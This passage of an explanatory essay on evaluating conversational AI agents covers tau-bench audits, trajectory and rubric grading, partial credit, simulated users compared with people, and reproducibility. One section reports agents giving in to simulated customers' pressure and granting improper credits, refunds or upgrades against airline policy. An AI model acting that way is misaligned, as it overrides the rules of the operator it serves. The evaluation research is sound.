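| Claude Opus 4.1 | 63.0% | 77.9% |

On the original tasks, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 looked equally good. On the corrected ones, Opus 4.5 led by about 10 points, and Sonnet 4.5 no longer led Opus 4.1. In the Terminal-Bench audit described earlier, repairs changed scores a lot but left the ranking almost intact. Here the faults lowered some models' scores more than others', partly because only fairly capable models can find unexpected solutions. Anthropic had an interest in corrections that helped its newest model, but it submitted them to the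 benchmark's developers, and outside researchers have also found serious faults in the airline tasks.

### Half of the airline tasks were faulty

The most detailed outside check appeared in May 2026. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, studied the records of 13 models on the original airline section, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks:

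| Fault | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The reference solution conflicts with the policy | 9 | It cancels a basic economy ticket that doesn't qualify |
| The user's instructions are ambiguous | 8 | They don't say which reservation to cancel |
| The database, a tool or the grading is wrong | 8 | The cabin upgrade tool changes only the price |

Complete requests are meant to prevent ambiguity, but eight of the tasks are ambiguous. In principle, an agent can resolve an ambiguity by asking the simulated user. But if the user's private instructions don't contain the answer, the simulated user has to make one up, and it may differ from the one the reference solution is based on.

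When Kirgis and colleagues removed the 25 faulty tasks, the models' average pass^5 rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. The average on the removed tasks follows from these figures. Because each half of the benchmark has 25 tasks, the original average is midway between the averages of the two halves:

20.8 = (40.0 + x) / 2, so x = 1.6

Models therefore passed the faulty tasks on all five attempts only 1.6% of the time, or in about 5 of the 325 combinations of model and task. They may still have passed some of these tasks on some attempts, since pass^5 gives no credit for four successes out of five. But when measured by consistent success, the faulty half of the benchmark produced almost nothing except failures.

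The way the researchers found the faults probably exaggerates the increase a little. They first looked for tasks that almost no model passed and tasks that stronger models failed more often than weaker ones. They used these to write instructions for two language models, which then searched failed runs for faults. Removing tasks partly because models failed them is bound to raise the average. Searching failed runs also can't reveal faults that let bad runs pass, such as those in the refusal tasks that reward inaction, so the corrected figure still includes those errors.

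Most of the faults seem to be real, however. Kirgis and colleagues checked every task by hand before learning that Amazon's researchers had already audited the same benchmark. Kirgis's team had flagged 20 of the 24 tasks that Amazon flagged.

The records also showed differences between models that pass^5 doesn't measure. In 13 of the 25 sound tasks, the simulated user is told to pressure the agent to break the airline's policy. Kirgis and colleagues used a language model to find runs where the agent gave in and granted an improper credit, refund or upgrade. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in.

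A run in which the agent gives in normally fails the database check too, but the score doesn't separate these errors from less harmful ones, such as failing to complete a valid change. Real customers would soon learn that an agent gives refunds to people who insist, so an airline would have good reason to prefer Gemini 2.5 Flash. The 13 tasks are too few to support the paper's prediction that some agents would fail catastrophically in such conditions, but the result is a good reason to read the records as well as count the passes.

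### Scoring the trajectory

A grader that reads the trajectory can see errors that leave no trace in the final state. Anthropic illustrates the options with an imaginary refund for a frustrated customer. One check looks at the final state, where the ticket should be resolved and the refund processed. The others use the trajectory:

- **Required actions.** The agent must verify the customer's identity, process a refund of no more than $100 and send a confirmation.
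- **A turn limit.** The conversation may last at most ten turns.
- **A rubric.** A language model judges whether the agent showed empathy, explained the outcome clearly and based its answer on the policy it had looked up.

Some actions should be checked separately because the final database may not show whether the agent took them. For example, an agent that skips the identity check and happens to refund the right customer leaves the same database as one that asked for proof. A test can also forbid actions, such as opening a file of credentials.

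It's easy to require too many actions, though. Anthropic's matching example for a coding agent requires it to read certain files, edit a file and run the tests, but an agent that already has the relevant code in its context may not need to open the file again. Anthropic says the example shows every available check, and that in practice graders of coding agents rely mostly on tests of the finished code. A sensible rule is to require an action only if leaving it out would be wrong even when the result is right. Under this rule, an agent would have to verify identity but usually wouldn't have to open a particular file.

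**Ordered milestones** are a less rigid alternative to a list of required tool calls. ToolSandbox, a 2024 benchmark with a simulated user, uses them to follow an agent's progress in more detail than a pass or fail at the end. A milestone is an event or state that a good run should reach, and some milestones have to come before others. For the traveller whose employer requires approval for expensive fares, they might be:

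1. The agent knows that the destination is Portland, Maine.
2. The agent knows the fare and the approval limit.
3. The manager has approved the fare.
4. The reservation exists.

The first two can happen in either order, but the third must come before the fourth. An agent that books first and gets approval afterwards would end with the same reservation and approval on file, so checking only the final state could miss the breach.

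The wording of a milestone determines which approaches earn credit. If the first milestone were "opens the calendar", an agent that asked the traveller for the destination would miss it, although asking is a good way to find out. With "searches for flights to Portland, Maine", an agent could earn credit after either checking the calendar or asking. An agent that guessed correctly would also earn credit, though some designers would want it to fail.

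Turn limits are the simplest trajectory check and prevent a run from going on forever. In one OpenRouter example, GPT-4o mini proposed payments that didn't add up to the ticket price. The tool rejected them, and the model repeated the same call dozens of times until it reached the limit of 200 steps. A strict turn limit also penalizes asking too many questions. The first few don't affect the score, but the one that exceeds the limit fails the whole task. A gradual penalty more closely reflects the burden that questions place on users.

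### Rubrics and their judges

A rubric is a written set of criteria that a person or a language model applies to the record. Anthropic notes that language models can judge qualities that simple programs can't, such as tone, but that their scores vary between runs and need to be calibrated against human scores. Human graders are the usual standard, but they are slow and expensive.

The audit of the airline tasks offers a rare measure of how well such judges do. Kirgis and colleagues gave GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the full record of each failed run, the policy and the reference solution. The models had to decide whether the agent or the task was at fault. Compared with the researchers' own verdicts on the 50 tasks, the results were:

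| Judge | Tasks flagged | Share of its flags that were right | Share of the 25 faulty tasks it found | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's researchers | 24 | 83% | 80% | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 73% | 96% | 80% |
| GPT-5 | 35 | 66% | 92% | 72% |

The models found nearly all the faulty tasks but also flagged many sound ones, so they were useful for narrowing a search but not for making the final decision. Because the researchers flagged exactly half of the tasks, a judge that guessed at random would agree with them about 50% of the time. Two teams of human experts reached only 82% agreement, so some of the models' apparent errors may be cases where careful people disagree. Both models are more than a year old.

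These judges were deciding whether a task was fair, which is harder than many rubric questions. "Did the agent check the customer's identity before issuing the refund?" leaves much less room for disagreement than "Was the agent empathetic?" Kirgis and colleagues recommend starting with a broad question, reading records to see what confuses the judge, and narrowing the question to specific conditions. Researchers should then compare the judge with people on records not used to write the rubric. How accurate the judge must be depends on the purpose. For rare disasters such as a deleted database, it mainly needs to avoid missing any, because false alarms are quick to check by hand.

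One objection is that customers care only about results, so an agent that succeeds by an unexpected route has still succeeded. Kirgis and colleagues reply that a test is supposed to predict what the agent will do next time, and that success through a dangerous step or an accidental shortcut predicts less. This reply is convincing for steps that put someone at risk, but it doesn't justify marking an agent down for an unusual, harmless route.

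### Partial credit and alternative routes

Tau-bench combines its checks by multiplying their scores, so one failure makes the whole score zero. If it had given equal credit for each of the five downgrades and for the saving quoted to the customer, GPT-4o mini's run with the wrong saving would have scored 5/6, or 83%. That seems closer to what the customer received. Partial credit also helps on tasks so hard that almost every run fails, because it can show which agents came closest.

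Partial credit works badly when the parts of a task depend on one another. An agent that books the right traveller on the right day within the fare limit, but to the wrong Portland, would score 75% for getting three of four details right, even though the ticket is useless. Partial credit can also hide a serious breach, since an agent that completes nine of ten steps but skips the identity check would score 90%.

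Requiring every step avoids this but penalizes agents for taking valid alternative routes. Suppose a grader requires ten steps, and a capable agent has a 3% chance of validly skipping each one. If these chances are independent, the agent completes all ten steps in only 0.97¹⁰, or about 74%, of its good runs, and the grader wrongly fails the other 26%. With partial credit, the agent would lose only 3% of the points on average. As the list of required steps grows, the test increasingly measures whether an agent works the way the test's designer would.

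Final-state checks make the opposite error more often, because they accept any route to the expected result, including a reckless one. They can also reject a good result that nobody expected, as with some of Opus 4.5's flight changes. Which error is worse depends on the task. Skipping a verification step in banking may be unacceptable even if the balance is right, but few people care what order an agent reads files in before fixing a bug.

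Many designers therefore combine the methods. Anthropic describes hybrids in which some checks are compulsory and others add to a weighted total. Artificial Analysis runs two benchmarks that illustrate this, although neither is mainly about conversation. AutomationBench-AA, a test of business software tasks, scores the share of objectives that an agent completes without breaking a safety rule. In the other, a test of legal work, three judges grade each document against a list of criteria, but a document with a serious fabrication gets no credit even if it meets every criterion.

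In the traveller example, a similar scheme would fail any run that booked without a required approval or bought a ticket to the wrong city. It would give partial credit for extras such as an aisle seat. The tests could also record whether the agent found the destination by asking or by searching, so that developers can study the difference, but this would not affect the score.

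## Whether simulated users behave like people

A simulated user controls what information the agent gets and when, so its habits affect the agent's score. A developer can judge a simulated user by whether it follows the private instructions it gets from the test and by whether it behaves like a real person.

A simulated user's instructions can conflict with behaving like a real person. Suppose the instructions are to name the state only if the agent asks. A simulated traveller that opens with "Portland, Maine" breaks them, though many real travellers would write that. A real traveller might also misread a fare or give the wrong date. A simulated user that made the same mistakes would be more lifelike, but the agent could then be failed for the user's mistake, because the grader accepts only one particular reservation.

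A simulated user's ability to follow instructions matters most when a developer wants to compare agents fairly, and its realism matters most for predicting how an agent will do with customers.

### Following the private instructions

In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) measured the first standard on the tau-bench tasks. They tested seven models as the simulated user on 375 telecom, airline, retail and banking tasks, and kept GPT-5.5 as the agent throughout. For each task, Claude Opus 4.8 turned the private instructions into a checklist of about six items, such as inventing no facts and waiting for the agent to ask. A simulated user passed a conversation only if it met every item that applied.

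| Simulated user | Agent's mean score | Conversations in which the user followed every instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.6% | 86.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.4% | 77.8% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 77.9% | 61.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 73.7% | 84.5% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 72.0% | 75.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 72.0% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 64.4% | 59.9% |

The agent's mean score varied by 15.2 points depending on which model simulated the user, although the agent never changed. Without GPT-5.4 mini, the range is 7.6 points. Each simulated user attempted each task only once, so small differences in the table may be due to chance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 broke its instructions more often than Gemma 4 31B, although it cost about ten times as much per conversation.

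In 24.4% of the conversations where the agent succeeded, the simulated user had broken at least one instruction, most often by volunteering information. One simulated customer opened a telecom conversation with a name and phone number the agent hadn't asked for.

Jain and Sandhu counted 480 failures of this kind and 134 in which the simulated user strayed from its goal, for example by stopping too early. When the user strayed, the agent's success rate was 51.5 points lower on average. When the user volunteered information, the success rate was 4.3 points lower on average, though slightly higher in the median comparison.

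Simulated users who volunteer too much information barely change the score, because tau-bench mainly checks the final state and GPT-5.5 would usually have obtained the information anyway. In successful conversations with these users, the agent made 1.06 fewer tool calls and asked 0.26 fewer questions on average.

A test of clarifying questions is meant to measure those lost steps, and the developer cannot tell from the final score that the agent never had to ask.

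Simulated users broke some of their other instructions in stranger ways. Gemma 4 26B, for example, told the agent that it was turning off airplane mode but never used the tool that controls the phone, and the agent still passed.

The checklist is imperfect, since Claude Opus 4.8 both wrote and applied it. In the telecom section, a program can check whether the user took the required actions on the phone. It found 54 conversations in which the user had missed a required action, and in 23 of them Claude had marked every checklist item as passed.

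### Replacing the simulated user with people

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues tested the second standard in *Lost in Simulation* (January 2026). They first varied which model simulated the user on all 115 of tau-bench's retail tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the user to 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. They then paid people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer in four tasks each. The agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with the US participants.

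People attempted only 18 of the tasks, and on those 18 the gap between human and simulated success is 4.8 points, rather than the more than 20 points it appears to be. The researchers chose the 18 after running every task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and user. They picked three tasks that never succeeded, three that succeeded once, and so on up to three that succeeded all five times, so simulated success on this selection is 50.0% by design.

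An average can hide errors in opposite directions, so Seshadri and colleagues also compared people with the simulated user at each level of difficulty:

calibration error = Σ wᵢ × |hᵢ − sᵢ|

Here hᵢ is the agent's success rate with people on tasks at level i, sᵢ is its success rate with the simulated user, and wᵢ is the share of the human conversations at that level. A perfect match would give an error of zero. For the US participants, the error was 15.1 points.

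The largest differences were on tasks that never succeeded in simulation, where people succeeded 30.8% of the time, and on tasks with 60% simulated success, where people succeeded 39.0% of the time. Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulated users make the hardest tasks look harder than they are and moderately difficult ones look easier.

### How much of the error comes from selection

The first half of that conclusion depends partly on how the researchers grouped the tasks. If an agent completes a task 20% of the time, it has a 0.8⁵, or 33%, chance of failing five times in a row, which would put the task in the 0% group. On new attempts, the agent would probably do better than 0%, even with the same simulated user. The opposite happens in the 100% group, where the agent completed some tasks five times out of five by luck and would probably do worse on new attempts.

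A rough calculation shows how large this effect could be. If the tasks' true success rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, a task with k successes in five attempts has an expected true rate of (k + 1)/7.

| Successes in five attempts | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated rate used in the comparison | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| Expected rate on new attempts | 14% | 29% | 43% | 57% | 71% | 86% |

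The two rows differ by 8.6 points on average. On this assumption, more than half of the 15.1-point error and nearly half of the difference on the hardest tasks would appear even if people behaved exactly like the simulated user. The exact shares are uncertain because the true spread is unknown.

Selection doesn't explain the result at 60%, where the expected rate barely changes. But only three tasks are at that level, so one unusual task could account for much of the difference.

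The difficulty levels were unstable. When Seshadri and colleagues told the simulated user to be less polite and ran the 18 tasks again, 11 moved to a different level. A better design would use one set of simulated runs to choose the tasks and a second set to compare with people.

### Differences between groups of people

Selection can't easily explain the differences between groups of participants, because the researchers assigned tasks to everyone from the same set of 18.

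| Participants | Agent's success rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 points |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 points |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

The difference between the two US groups remained statistically significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The differences between countries were not significant. Among Americans aged 55 and over, the gap between dialects reached 19 points, though only 22 participants in that comparison spoke African American Vernacular English.

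The simulated average of 50.0% almost matches the result for speakers of Standard American English, but it is more than ten points too high for the other US group. A company that relied on this average would miss a serious difference in how well the agent serves the two groups.

The cause is less clear, because all the speakers of African American Vernacular English in the study identified as Black and all the speakers of Standard American English as White, so dialect may not be the only relevant difference. One clue is that the agent more often took the right action with the wrong details for speakers of African American Vernacular English, in 39.0% of conversations compared with 25.2%.

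Seshadri and colleagues found that giving the simulated user a typical name and a home city didn't reliably reduce calibration error. The error fell by 7.9 points for India but rose by 8.6 for Kenya.

### A larger comparison

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, March 2026) is a broader study with GPT-5.2 as the agent. It covered all 165 original airline and retail tasks, with 451 people and 31 simulated users. Three separate groups of people each did all the tasks, so the researchers could also measure how much one group of people differs from another.

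They combined six scores, each from 0 to 100, into an average that they call the User-Sim Index. Four of the scores compare behaviour: how users write, how they give information, how they handle uncertainty and how they react when things go wrong. The fifth uses the calibration error, and the sixth compares the ratings that users gave the agent afterwards. For each behaviour, the formula is

similarity = 100 × 2 × min(m, h) / (m + h)

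where m is the figure for the simulated user and h is the figure for people. For example, people used a polite expression in 15.3% of their messages and GPT-4o did so in 49.0%, which gives a similarity of about 48.

The best simulated user, DeepSeek V3.1, scored 76.0 on the index. The groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

Part of the difference is in how people give information. About 29% of their messages contained three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. In one task, a customer named Daiki Johnson wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, the human participant wrote "Daiki Johnson 80273", and later wasn't sure which order it was. That conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o answered the same questions in full sentences, confirmed the order number and the refund method together, and finished in three turns.

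GPT-4o also expressed doubt in 14.6% of its messages, compared with 7.3% of people's messages. When the agent pulled up the wrong flight, the human participant repeated "Wrong reservation", while GPT-4o apologised and suggested something else to do.

These measures are approximate because they rely on word lists and simple patterns. For example, the score for reacting to errors counts angry words anywhere in a conversation, whether or not the agent had just made a mistake.

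The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose simulated users, up to 77.8% of the time. Zhou, Sun and colleagues call this an "easy mode", in which the agent avoids the difficult parts of the conversation because users are polite and explain everything early.

This explanation is plausible, but the index is a poor predictor of which simulated users produce accurate success rates. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the fourth-lowest index of the 31, at 60.3, but its calibration error was 8.1 points, the same as the error between groups of people. GPT-5.1 scored 73.5 on the index and had an error of 17.2 points. A simulated user can evidently write very differently from a person and still lead the agent to succeed about as often as it does with people.

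The selection problem is also less likely to affect these errors, because the researchers based each task's difficulty on the average across all the simulated users rather than on five runs with one of them.

### Automatic scores and people's judgments

After each conversation, the participants said whether the agent had completed the task. Their answers were only weakly associated with tau-bench's automatic score (0.168 on a scale from 0 to 1). They judged 70.6% of the runs scored as failures to be successful, and 33% of the runs scored as passes to be unsuccessful or only partly successful.

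The participants may have been wrong, because a customer can't see the database and may not notice that the agent charged the wrong card. A customer may also be pleased with a refund that the policy forbids. But the automatic score has faults too, since the audit found errors in half of the airline tasks. The score also measures whether the agent did what the company required, while the survey measures whether the customer felt well served.

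Simulated users can't yet replace human survey respondents. Zhou, Sun and colleagues had GPT-5.1 rate conversations that people had also rated. It gave much higher scores than people did for how human the agent seemed and for willingness to use the agent again, but slightly lower scores for whether the agent had completed the task.

### Where the two studies seem to disagree

In both *Lost in Simulation* and *Mind the Sim2Real Gap*, the agent usually did somewhat worse with people than with simulated users. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* reports that simulated users generally make the agent's job easier. *Lost in Simulation* reports that people did better than the simulated user on the hardest tasks, but selection may explain much of this exception.

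The success rates with people, 45.2% and 63.6%, are not directly comparable because the studies used different agents and tasks and treated participants' mistakes differently. Zhou, Sun and colleagues used GPT-5 to screen the conversations and kept only those in which the participant had made a reasonable effort, followed the instructions and invented no facts. When they checked the screening on 51 conversations, GPT-5 rejected 15, and one of the researchers thought 6 of those should have passed.

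Seshadri and colleagues left users' mistakes in the results. They examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with the simulated user, and blamed the user alone for 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of those with the simulated user. Screening out careless participants in the larger study therefore probably raised its success rate and made people look more like simulated users than they are.

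However, the experiment itself may have caused some of these mistakes. A participant who has just read a paragraph about someone else's order can confuse two items more easily than a customer with the wrong keyboard on the desk.

### Participants were playing a role too

The people in both studies were paid to pursue a goal that someone else had written. They had no money at stake, and Seshadri and colleagues told them not to make up information beyond their instructions. Showing that simulated users behave like these participants is therefore only indirect evidence that they behave like customers.

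*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) compares simulated customers with records of real purchases and finds that the distortion is concentrated among people who didn't buy. In tau-bench, the instructions fix what the customer wants, so a simulated user can't decide that a replacement isn't worth the price. A paid participant role-playing the same instructions can't easily do so either, so comparing the two may not reveal this distortion at all.

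Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, avoided role-play by starting from 351 sessions in which real users worked with agents on projects such as web apps, games and design files. A language model turned each session into a profile of the user's goal, requirements and manner, and a simulated user with that profile then worked with a new agent. The difficulty is that nobody knows what the original user would have said about the new agent's work.

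The researchers compared six simulated users on how well they matched the ranking of agents based on real users' reactions, the overall pattern of real users' behaviour, and the particular user being simulated. None was best at all three.

They also tested other researchers' methods for measuring realism. They spoiled a simulated user in ten ways, for example by changing its goal or telling it to approve broken work, and checked whether each method gave it a lower score. Three existing methods detected only five or six of the ten faults, and their combined scores were higher for the simulated users that accepted broken work.

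The new method detected all ten faults, though Zhou, Hsu and colleagues developed it in response to gaps that these faults had exposed. Its measures of overall behaviour missed one fault, in which the simulated user ended conversations before checking the work. The normal simulated user talked for longer than real people, so ending its conversations early made it look more lifelike. The method detected this fault only by comparing individual sessions.

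### The case for using simulated users anyway

Defenders of simulated users can accept most of these criticisms. Their main argument is that developers need to compare agents, and a simulated user doesn't have to be a perfect copy of a person to help with that. It can bring the same goal and personality to every agent, as many times as the developer likes and at little expense.

A simulated user can change the ranking of agents if it helps some more than others, but not if it raises every score equally. Suppose one travel agent asks good questions and another rarely asks any. A user who volunteers everything will help the second agent more, and the two may score the same. The studies by Seshadri and colleagues and by Zhou, Sun and colleagues can't show how often this happens, because people talked to only one agent in each study.

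For *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) paid 107 people to hold 909 conversations with nine assistants, about half on mathematics problems and half on writing a document. The participants rated each assistant from 1 to 10. GPT-4o then took the participants' place as the user and rated the assistants in the new conversations.

The researchers sorted the conversations into 27 groups, each combining one assistant with a level of difficulty or a type of document, and compared the two sets of ratings. The figures are rank correlations, where 1 means the same order:

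| Who played the user | Mathematics tutoring | Document writing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with basic instructions | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o with a profile of the participant | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| The participants themselves, with GPT-4o only rating | 0.83 | 0.89 |

The last row shows roughly the best a simulated user could achieve with this rater. With a profile, GPT-4o came close to it in tutoring but fell well short in document writing. A conversation cost about $0.10 with the simulated user and $5 to $7 with a person.

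The profiles described traits such as how long the participant's messages were, how they gave feedback and, in some versions, which mathematical ideas they found difficult. In tutoring, a profile of how the person interacted worked best. It also shortened the simulated user's messages from about 90 words to 24, while people's messages were 16 words long.

This is the best evidence in favour of simulated users, but an important weakness is that Dou and colleagues extracted each profile from the same human conversation they later used for comparison. A participant who complained often may have had a poor assistant, and the complaints then become part of the profile. Some of the agreement could therefore come from reusing the conversation. A stronger test would take the profiles from one set of conversations and the ratings from another.

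The assistants also differed widely in quality. In document writing, people gave similar ratings to all of them except the two small Phi-3 models, which makes the results stronger evidence that a simulated user can identify a poor assistant than that it can rank several good ones. Still, in a comparison with real users on very different tasks, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues found that the simulated user from SimulatorArena was the best of the six they tested at ranking agents.

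### Models trained to be users

A second defence is that today's simulated users imitate people poorly because most are models trained for the opposite role, that of a helpful, thorough and agreeable assistant. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, instead trained models to predict the user's side of about 344,000 real conversations with a chatbot, including when the user stopped.

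The larger model, UserLM-8b, resembled people more closely than GPT-4o did. Its opening messages were as varied in wording as real ones, and a detector of AI-written text gave them an average 80% chance of being human-written, compared with 90% for real messages and 3% for GPT-4o's. It was also much better than GPT-4o at ending a conversation when the real user had. Stronger assistants were not consistently better at simulating users, which supports the view that models need specific training for that role.

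Naous and colleagues then had GPT-4o help different simulated users with mathematics and programming tasks. It scored 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. The researchers interpret the lower score as a more realistic estimate. But no people attempted these tasks, so the experiment can't show which score is closer to what GPT-4o would achieve with human users.

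An assistant can also score lower because the simulated user has changed the task. UserLM-8b added demands that were not part of the original goal in 43.8% of cases, whereas GPT-4o did so in 1.1%. For example, it might require a function to be named "rabbit", or forbid the use of Python's built-in functions for finding the smallest and largest values. Real users do make such demands, so this may be realistic. However, a program that meets them could fail the original tests, which would lower the assistant's score even though it did what the user asked.

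This weakness shows in customer-service tasks, which come with detailed private instructions. In the comparison by Zhou, Sun and colleagues, UserLM-8b scored 62.0 on the index, below GPT-4o's 71.2. It included nearly twice as many order numbers and other identifiers per message as people did, and it sometimes introduced itself as a customer service agent. The other three purpose-built models also lowered the agent's success rate below its rate with human users. Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute this to difficulty following complicated instructions rather than greater realism.

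*CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) reached a similar result using 483 of the human conversations from that study. The agent succeeded in 61% of those conversations. With UserLM-8b as the user, the success rate differed from that figure by 39 points, compared with 9 points for GPT-5.4 mini with the benchmark's ordinary instructions. Yet UserLM-8b scored highest on one of the two measures of natural behaviour among the simulated users built on small Llama models.

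They also tried a trained system that turns the style of real users into written instructions that any language model can follow. This reduced the error from 21 points to 12 for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, left it at 9 for GPT-5.4 mini, and raised it from 21 to 35 for Llama 3.1 8B.

Handwritten instructions can also make simulated users less realistic. Zhou, Sun and colleagues told GPT-5 mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty and show frustration after errors. It became less polite, as intended, but it also expressed uncertainty roughly twice as often as people did. Its calibration error on 50 tasks rose from 18 points to 29.

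Purpose-built models may still improve. UserLM-8b has only eight billion parameters, and it outperformed a one-billion-parameter version on all six of the researchers' measures of behaviour. A larger model might keep the natural manner and also follow detailed instructions. Researchers would need to check this by comparing it with people, using the same tasks and several agents, because a more natural style has not reliably brought more accurate results.

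Zhou, Sun and colleagues suggest that developers compare agents broadly with simulated users, then have people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each area. Developers would then report whether the agents' ranking stays the same. For a test of clarifying questions, it would also make sense to check how often the simulated user gave away the missing detail before the agent asked.

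## How far a conversational test can be repeated

When a developer runs the same agents through the same conversational test twice, the results can match in four ways:

- Every message is identical.
- The messages differ, but the conversations have the same distribution. For example, agents ask questions and users volunteer details about as often as before.
- The average score is the same.
- The agents finish in the same order.

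When a conversational test is repeated, the conversations and scores can change while the ranking of the agents stays the same. Suppose agent A books 60% of trips correctly and agent B books 45%. A month later, with a different simulated user, every conversation is different and the scores are 70% and 56%, but A still leads. That is enough to choose between the agents, but not to tell an airline how many bookings will go wrong.

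Conversations can also differ even when the average score is the same. On the telecom tasks, Jain and Sandhu's agent scored 94.7% whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1 mini played the user. But Sonnet followed all its instructions in only 47.4% of its conversations, compared with 73.7% for GPT-4.1 mini.

### Ways to supply the user's side

How closely a test can be repeated depends largely on who or what replies to the agent.

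| The user's side | What stays fixed | Cost | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reply | The request | Nothing beyond running the agent | Whether the agent would use an answer |
| Fixed script | Every user message and its order | Writing the script | Whether a question draws out a missing detail |
| Recorded messages | A real person's words | Collecting records and protecting privacy | How that person would have answered a different question |
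| Prepared facts, released on request | The facts, and sometimes their wording | Writing and checking the facts, and matching questions to them | Users who volunteer details or change their minds |
| Free language model | The instructions, model and settings | $0.006 to $0.18 per conversation for Jain and Sandhu's seven users | How often real people behave that way |
| Recruited people | The goal and instructions | $5 to $7 per conversation in SimulatorArena | What people do when their own money is at stake |
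| Live use | The version of the product | Real customers bear the mistakes | How another agent would have handled the same conversation |

AM-Bench gives no replies, and the evolving-intent test mostly uses a script, so both are easy to repeat.

Recorded messages are both real and fixed, but they were written in reply to an earlier agent's questions. Suppose that agent asked "Oregon or Maine?" and the traveller, who wanted Portland, Maine, replied "The second one." If a new agent asks "Friday the 7th or the 14th?", the recorded reply selects the 14th and leaves the destination unclear. If it asks "Maine or Oregon?", the same reply selects Oregon, and the grader counts the wrong destination as the agent's error.

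Zhou, Hsu and colleagues avoided this problem by turning their recorded sessions into profiles for a simulated user. Replaying messages works better when the user would have said the same thing regardless of the assistant's reply, as in the experiment that replaced the assistant's earlier replies with "Acknowledged".

An unconstrained language model playing the user can answer any question, but it may invent a different answer each time if its instructions don't cover the point. The simulated user in *VitaBench* (2025), a test built on everyday tasks, says "I don't know" instead. Two people checked 100 of its conversations and rated its faithfulness to the instructions 9.48 out of 10 on average. They found small variations, such as "prefer non-spicy food" in place of "cannot eat spicy", which the paper describes as natural. But an agent could reasonably treat the first as a preference and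 the second as a rule, and book different restaurants.

*Testing Agentic Service Systems* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) lists what a tester should keep the same between runs for each way of simulating a user. If the simulated user follows rules, the tester should keep the same rules, rule version and random seed (the number that determines a program's random choices). If a language model plays the user, the tester should also keep the same model, instructions and anything the model remembers between conversations.

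### DiscoBench

Some tests prepare facts in advance and release them when the agent asks, which keeps the content of the answers fixed while still letting the agent decide what to ask. ClarEval, AppWorld-UL and DiscoBench work this way. Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *When Search Agents Should Ask*, built DiscoBench, a June 2026 test of web-search agents, from 211 questions, mostly in Chinese, that each take several steps to answer.

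One question starts with a game by the Chinese studio Pathea Games and leads, through the game's publisher, to a date in another game's history. In the original wording, the first game won a bronze prize at the GWB Indie Game Awards. The researchers changed this to "won an award", which fits both *My Time at Portia* and *My Time at Sandrock*. If the agent asks about the award, the simulated user names the prize. If the agent guesses *Portia*, it can still find a publisher and continue with no sign of the mistake.

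The 211 questions contain 463 such problems, one to three each. In 125 of the problems, the question states something false. In the rest, the question could refer to several people or things, several versions or dates, or several ways of ranking. For each problem, the researchers wrote and checked a clue that resolves it.

They ran each agent without any hint that questions might be ambiguous, then with instructions to watch for ambiguity and ask when necessary. Results for four of the 11 models were:

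| Model | Correct, no hint | Correct, with hint | Questions asked per task, no hint | Questions asked per task, with hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 43.1% | 50.2% | 0.84 | 1.40 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.8% | 53.1% | 0.81 | 1.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.8% | 38.9% | 0.58 | 1.05 |
| Qwen3.6 Max | 12.3% | 14.6% | 0.07 | 0.42 |

Ambiguity accounts for much of the difficulty. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 81.0% of the questions correctly in their unambiguous form. Without a hint, Qwen3.6 Max seldom asked anything, but when it did, it asked about the right thing 94.7% of the time, based on fewer than 20 questions.

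At the ambiguous steps, agents that searched and then asked were right 93.4% of the time on average. Agents that guessed after at most three searches were right 56.5% of the time, and those that guessed after more searches were right 51.9% of the time. Tao and colleagues conclude that agents often keep searching when they should ask. The high success rate after asking supports this, since the clue usually resolved the ambiguity. The lower success rate of guesses made after more searches is weaker evidence, because agents probably search longer on harder steps.

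DiscoBench fixes its questions, clues and correct answers, but no one can reproduce its conversations exactly. The agents search through Tavily, a commercial service whose results change as the web changes and as the company adjusts its ranking. Tao and colleagues therefore describe a score as an average over many possible states of the search engine. They advise running all the agents within a short period and publishing the raw search results. But saved results help only with searches that an earlier agent made. If a new agent words its search differently, there is no saved result for it, just as there is no saved reply when an agent asks the traveller a new question.

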